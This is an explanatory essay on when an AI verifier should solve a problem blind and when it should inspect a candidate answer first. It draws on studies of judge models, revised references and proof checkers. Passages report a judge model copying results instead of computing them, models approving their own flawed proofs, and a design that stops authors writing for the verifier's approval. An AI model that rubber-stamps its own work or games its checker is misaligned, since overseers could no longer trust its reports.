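Suppose a question asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A verifier that hasn't seen an answer might divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn, and 22 of them would leave a remainder before it reached 83. A verifier that sees the candidate answer, 83 × 97, needs only one multiplication.

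The candidate answer decides which numbers the verifier multiplies, but it can't change their product. If the answer had been 81 × 99, the check would have given 8,019 and exposed the mistake. A verifier can test a completed Sudoku grid against the rules in the same way, as long as it also confirms that the grid still contains the printed clues.

Such a check is sound only if someone does the test. A judge model may copy the product of 83 × 97 from the answer instead of calculating it, so it is safer to have a program do the multiplication. The test must also cover the whole claim. Checking every sum in the £84 solution, for example, doesn't test its method. If the answer were that 8,051 is prime, there would be no factors to multiply, and the verifier would have to search for them.

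### When a blind solution would reject the right answer

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro attempt a hard competition problem 200 times. Only one attempt gave the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The same model then checked each solution repeatedly. The right solution passed 98 per cent of its checks, and no solution that gave the answer 1 passed more than 36 per cent.

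If a verifier had solved this problem without seeing the proposed answer and then compared answers, it would have rejected 601 almost every time and accepted the wrong answer, 1, about 62 per cent of the time.

The model is old, and the researchers chose this problem to illustrate a rare right answer, but they found the same advantage across 140 reasoning problems. The most common of 200 answers was right on 75 problems, while the answer that did best in the checks was right on 97. A verifier that repeatedly solved a problem without seeing a proposed answer would tend to reach the most common one. But many models verify less accurately than they solve, so this result won't hold everywhere.

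The method of checking probably mattered. The verifier rewrote each solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. When the best solutions disagreed, it compared them in pairs and decided which was right wherever they diverged. Adding these comparisons raised the number of right answers on 500 mathematics problems from 457 to 467. Seeing a second answer helped here because the disagreement showed the verifier where to look.

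### Questions with many good answers

A judge's own solution can also be a poor standard when good answers differ. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to put the words "happy" and "joyful" in the correct word group. One response was "Emotions". The other put only "happy" under emotions. GPT-4's own answer was that the words were synonyms. Using that answer as its reference, GPT-4 criticized both responses for not mentioning synonyms and chose the worse one.

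RevisEval creates the reference from the response itself, by having a model revise the response to meet the request better. The judge then compares the original with the revision. When there are two responses, the model revises one chosen at random and uses the other for guidance. In the example, the revision was just "Emotions", and the judge chose the better response.

The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two responses with each kind of reference.

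| Test set | No reference | Its own blind answer | Revised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (mixed requests) | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended requests) | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar (precise instructions) | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.6% | 55.8% | 69.2% |

The blind answer worked slightly better than the revised reference on LLMBar, where a request usually has a single right response. It made results worse on open-ended requests and much worse on GPQA, probably because GPT-4 Turbo often got these difficult questions wrong. The revised reference avoided this problem, but on GPQA it was barely better than no reference.

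Even a good reference written by a person can mislead a judge if the task is open-ended enough. When GPT-4 scored story endings, its scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.24 with no reference, 0.18 with a human-written ending as the reference, and 0.25 with a revised ending. Extra computation doesn't explain RevisEval's advantage, since a majority vote of three judgments without a reference did worse than RevisEval on all three sets of requests.

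However, a revised reference is not independent evidence, because any mistake the reviser misses will appear in both the response and the reference. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does little harm when comparing two responses, because the reference will then be about equally close to both. That argument doesn't apply when a judge scores a single response. If a solution wrongly gives £84 and the revision keeps that figure, the answer will look correct. The method is therefore better suited to judging clarity or completeness than to checking facts.

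### Testing a wrong answer before solving

Seeing even an arbitrary answer can help a model solve a problem. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, the prompt included a possible answer and an instruction to check it before solving the problem step by step. This answer was always 1 for mathematics problems and a random option for multiple-choice science questions.

Eight open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, did better this way than when simply told to reason step by step. GPT-5 Nano's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 93.8 to 96.8 per cent, and GPT-5 Mini's on the science questions rose from 75.8 to 79.6 per cent. The open models wrote about 20 to 50 per cent more text, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. Offering 2025 instead of 1 as the answer made little difference.

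This seems to contradict the evidence that models drift towards numbers they have seen. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B showed anchoring in the experiment by Huang and colleagues but gained from checking an arbitrary answer here. The experiments differed more in what the model saw, what it had to do and what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | What the model saw | What it had to do | What the researchers measured |
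|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | An arbitrary number | Estimate a quantity | Whether the estimate moved with the number |
| Zhou | A persuasive wrong solution | Accept or reject it | How often the judge accepted it |
| *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* | A bare answer, usually wrong | Test the answer, then solve the problem | Whether the model's own final answer was right |

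In the last experiment, a model succeeds if it rejects the answer "1" and then solves the problem. The model is unlikely to accept "1", because that answer is seldom plausible and comes with no working to copy. The model also has to produce its own answer, a requirement that protected Zhou's judge too.

Offering the true answer helped the models far more than offering an arbitrary one. They may have recognised it as right, or they may have been more likely to adopt any plausible answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require offering plausible wrong answers, rather than an answer of 1, and counting how often the models adopted them.

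For programming tasks, where an arbitrary answer would be useless, the researchers gave the model its own first program to check. On one set of tasks, Qwen2.5-14B solved 70.0 per cent at the first attempt, 74.8 per cent after checking only the program, and 71.8 per cent after checking the program together with the reasoning behind it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 56.8, 61.5 and 56.2 per cent. Checking the program alone helped both models, but including the reasoning removed most or all of the benefit.

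### Problems that no judge can solve

On research problems, a judge may be unable to find the answer or tell whether someone else's is right. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) test whether a candidate solution helps a model solve a related problem whose answer is already known. The model reads the original problem and the candidate solution as a worked example, then attempts the related problem. The candidate's score is the share of attempts that succeed.

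One example problem is to find a number associated with a certain algebraic structure. A wrong solution starts well but counts the wrong kind of object. The related problem is to find the corresponding number for another structure, so a model that copies this method will probably fail there too.

Unlike a blind check, this method shows the model the candidate solution first, because it measures how the solution influences the model's attempt at a related problem. The solution can't change that problem's known answer, so it can't make a failed attempt count as a success.

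The experiment used 70 problems written by mathematicians and 122 variants. Each original problem had nine solutions from language models, four right and five wrong. GPT-OSS-120B ranked a right solution first 67 per cent of the time as an ordinary judge and 76 per cent with consequence-based scoring. Both methods used 64 attempts per solution.

The difference was greatest for solutions written by experts, which were often brief. The ordinary judge scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the new method. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had rated highly but that scored poorly on related problems. Of these, 71 per cent skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument.

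Consequence-based scoring kept its advantage on problems the model almost never solved, where the ordinary judge became much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. On easier contest problems, the ordinary judge did better. GPT-OSS-20B ranked a right solution first 94 per cent of the time as a judge and 86 per cent of the time with consequence-based scoring. The scoring probably did worse because the model could solve the related problems whatever example it had read.

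Related problems must therefore be neither too easy nor too hard, and someone has to know their answers. Mathematicians received about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. Model-generated problems also worked, although other models supplied the answers in that test. The score is still only indirect evidence that a solution is right, because a solution with a good method and an error in the last line may help a great deal, and a correct one may be too short to help at all.

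### Checking a proof without the author's notes

A theorem can have many valid proofs, so comparing a candidate proof with one written blind would reject good work. Formal proof systems avoid this by checking each step of the candidate against fixed rules. In the language Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that such a check conclusively accepts proofs and rejects non-proofs, whatever method produced them. It adds that no check of this kind exists for claims about the world, such as when Ada Holm was born, which definitions alone can't establish.

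The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its authors intended, so the system described in *Turing Agent* (2026) checks the translation of the theorem as well as the proof. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof, about 230,000 lines long, that a standard model of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) mentions a dispute over whether the formal statement captured the informal one. A mathematician can examine that question by reading the statement and its definitions, without following the proof.

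Many AI systems write proofs in ordinary language, and a verifier model has to judge whether each step follows. Designers now commonly hide the prover's working from the verifier. In Rethlas, which Liu describes, the proving agent keeps its notes between attempts, but the verifier starts afresh with each submission and receives only the written proof and its references.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that a model could find flaws in its final answer once they separated that answer from the reasoning behind it. They built Aletheia, Google DeepMind's proving agent, after noticing this. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that a long line of reasoning acts as misleading support for its conclusion, but they don't report a test that isolates the effect of this separation. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a related failure, in which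 a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

Aletheia stops without giving an answer when its verifier keeps rejecting its work. It answered fewer than 60 per cent of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82 per cent of those answers were right. But InfoQ (2026) quotes the researchers' caution that Aletheia makes more errors than human experts.

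Hiding the notes leaves other problems. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, first used the same model as author and verifier in separate calls, and it still missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. They then added checks that use evidence outside the proof. One compares the original problem, word for word, with the claim the proof establishes, because models sometimes proved an easier claim. Another checks each cited theorem against its source.

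With GPT-5.5, QED's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. Because it accepted so few, its error rate on accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16 per cent. The experiment doesn't show how many of the other 197 proofs were valid.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) hides the author's private reasoning from the verifier. It also hides from the author how the verifier reaches its judgment, which makes it harder to write for the verifier's approval. But the verifier in all these systems still sees the finished argument.

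### Which error costs more?

Suppose a verifier can solve 60 per cent of a set of problems. If it works out its own answer before seeing the candidate answer and then compares the two, it accepts 60 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones. If it sees the candidate answer first, it accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The table shows the errors it would make on 1,000 candidate answers.

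| Right answers among the 1,000 | Order | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Blind first | 280 | 6 |
| 700 | Answer first | 35 | 120 |
| 100 | Blind first | 40 | 18 |
| 100 | Answer first | 5 | 360 |

When 700 answers are right, working without seeing the answer first prevents 114 false acceptances but causes 245 more false rejections, so it is better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a right one. When only 100 answers are right, working blind is better unless a false rejection is about ten times as bad as a false acceptance.

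In research, rejecting a valid solution may well do more harm than accepting an invalid one. If an expert reads every solution the verifier accepts, a false acceptance wastes some of the expert's time, but a false rejection may lose a discovery. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore limit how many valid solutions a verifier may reject, then try to make it reject as many invalid ones as possible.

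The OSVerify system sees the solution throughout but splits the checking into two steps. A model first searches the whole solution, then smaller parts of it, for possible errors. In separate calls, a model decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution, which is easier than judging everything at once. On one set of research problems, the same model scored 0.68 at telling valid solutions from invalid ones and 0.90 at telling which suspected errors were real and serious, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

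With GPT-OSS-120B and a limit of 5 per cent on false rejections, a vote among repeated judgments rejected 38 per cent of invalid solutions to a set of university competition problems, while OSVerify rejected 70 per cent. If 5 per cent of all solutions were valid, an expert would need to read about 13 of the remaining solutions to find each valid one after the vote, and about 7 after OSVerify.

Strict step-by-step checking can also go wrong by failing to confirm valid proofs, which may leave out routine steps. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs that experts had already classified, 11 as valid and 10 as invalid. An ordinary judge that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. The step-by-step verifier failed to confirm 3 of the 11 valid ones.

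### Choosing the order

| Question | Favours working blind first | Favours seeing the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Can the verifier solve the task? | Yes, reliably | Rarely or never |
| Is the right answer unique? | Yes, or people can set good criteria in advance | No, and good answers differ widely |
| Does each step have an objective test? | No, the verifier has to use its judgment | Yes, and the answer can't influence the result |
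| Which error costs more? | Accepting a wrong answer | Rejecting a right one |

For the ticket problem, the first three conditions favour working blind. For the factors of 8,051, the objective test favours seeing the answer first.

When the conditions conflict, the verifier can often work out its own answer before seeing the candidate answer, then test the candidate's steps if the two disagree. A verifier that has to start with the candidate answer can still commit to a fixed standard for accepting it. In the protocol of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the verifier may choose each question based on the model's previous responses, but the rule for accepting the answer stays the same.

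The hardest case is a task that the verifier can't solve and whose steps have no objective test, such as a long medical argument outside its knowledge. The verifier can't produce a reliable answer of its own to compare with the given one, and reading the given answer first could persuade it to accept a mistake. It needs evidence from another source, and should leave the answer unverified until it has some.
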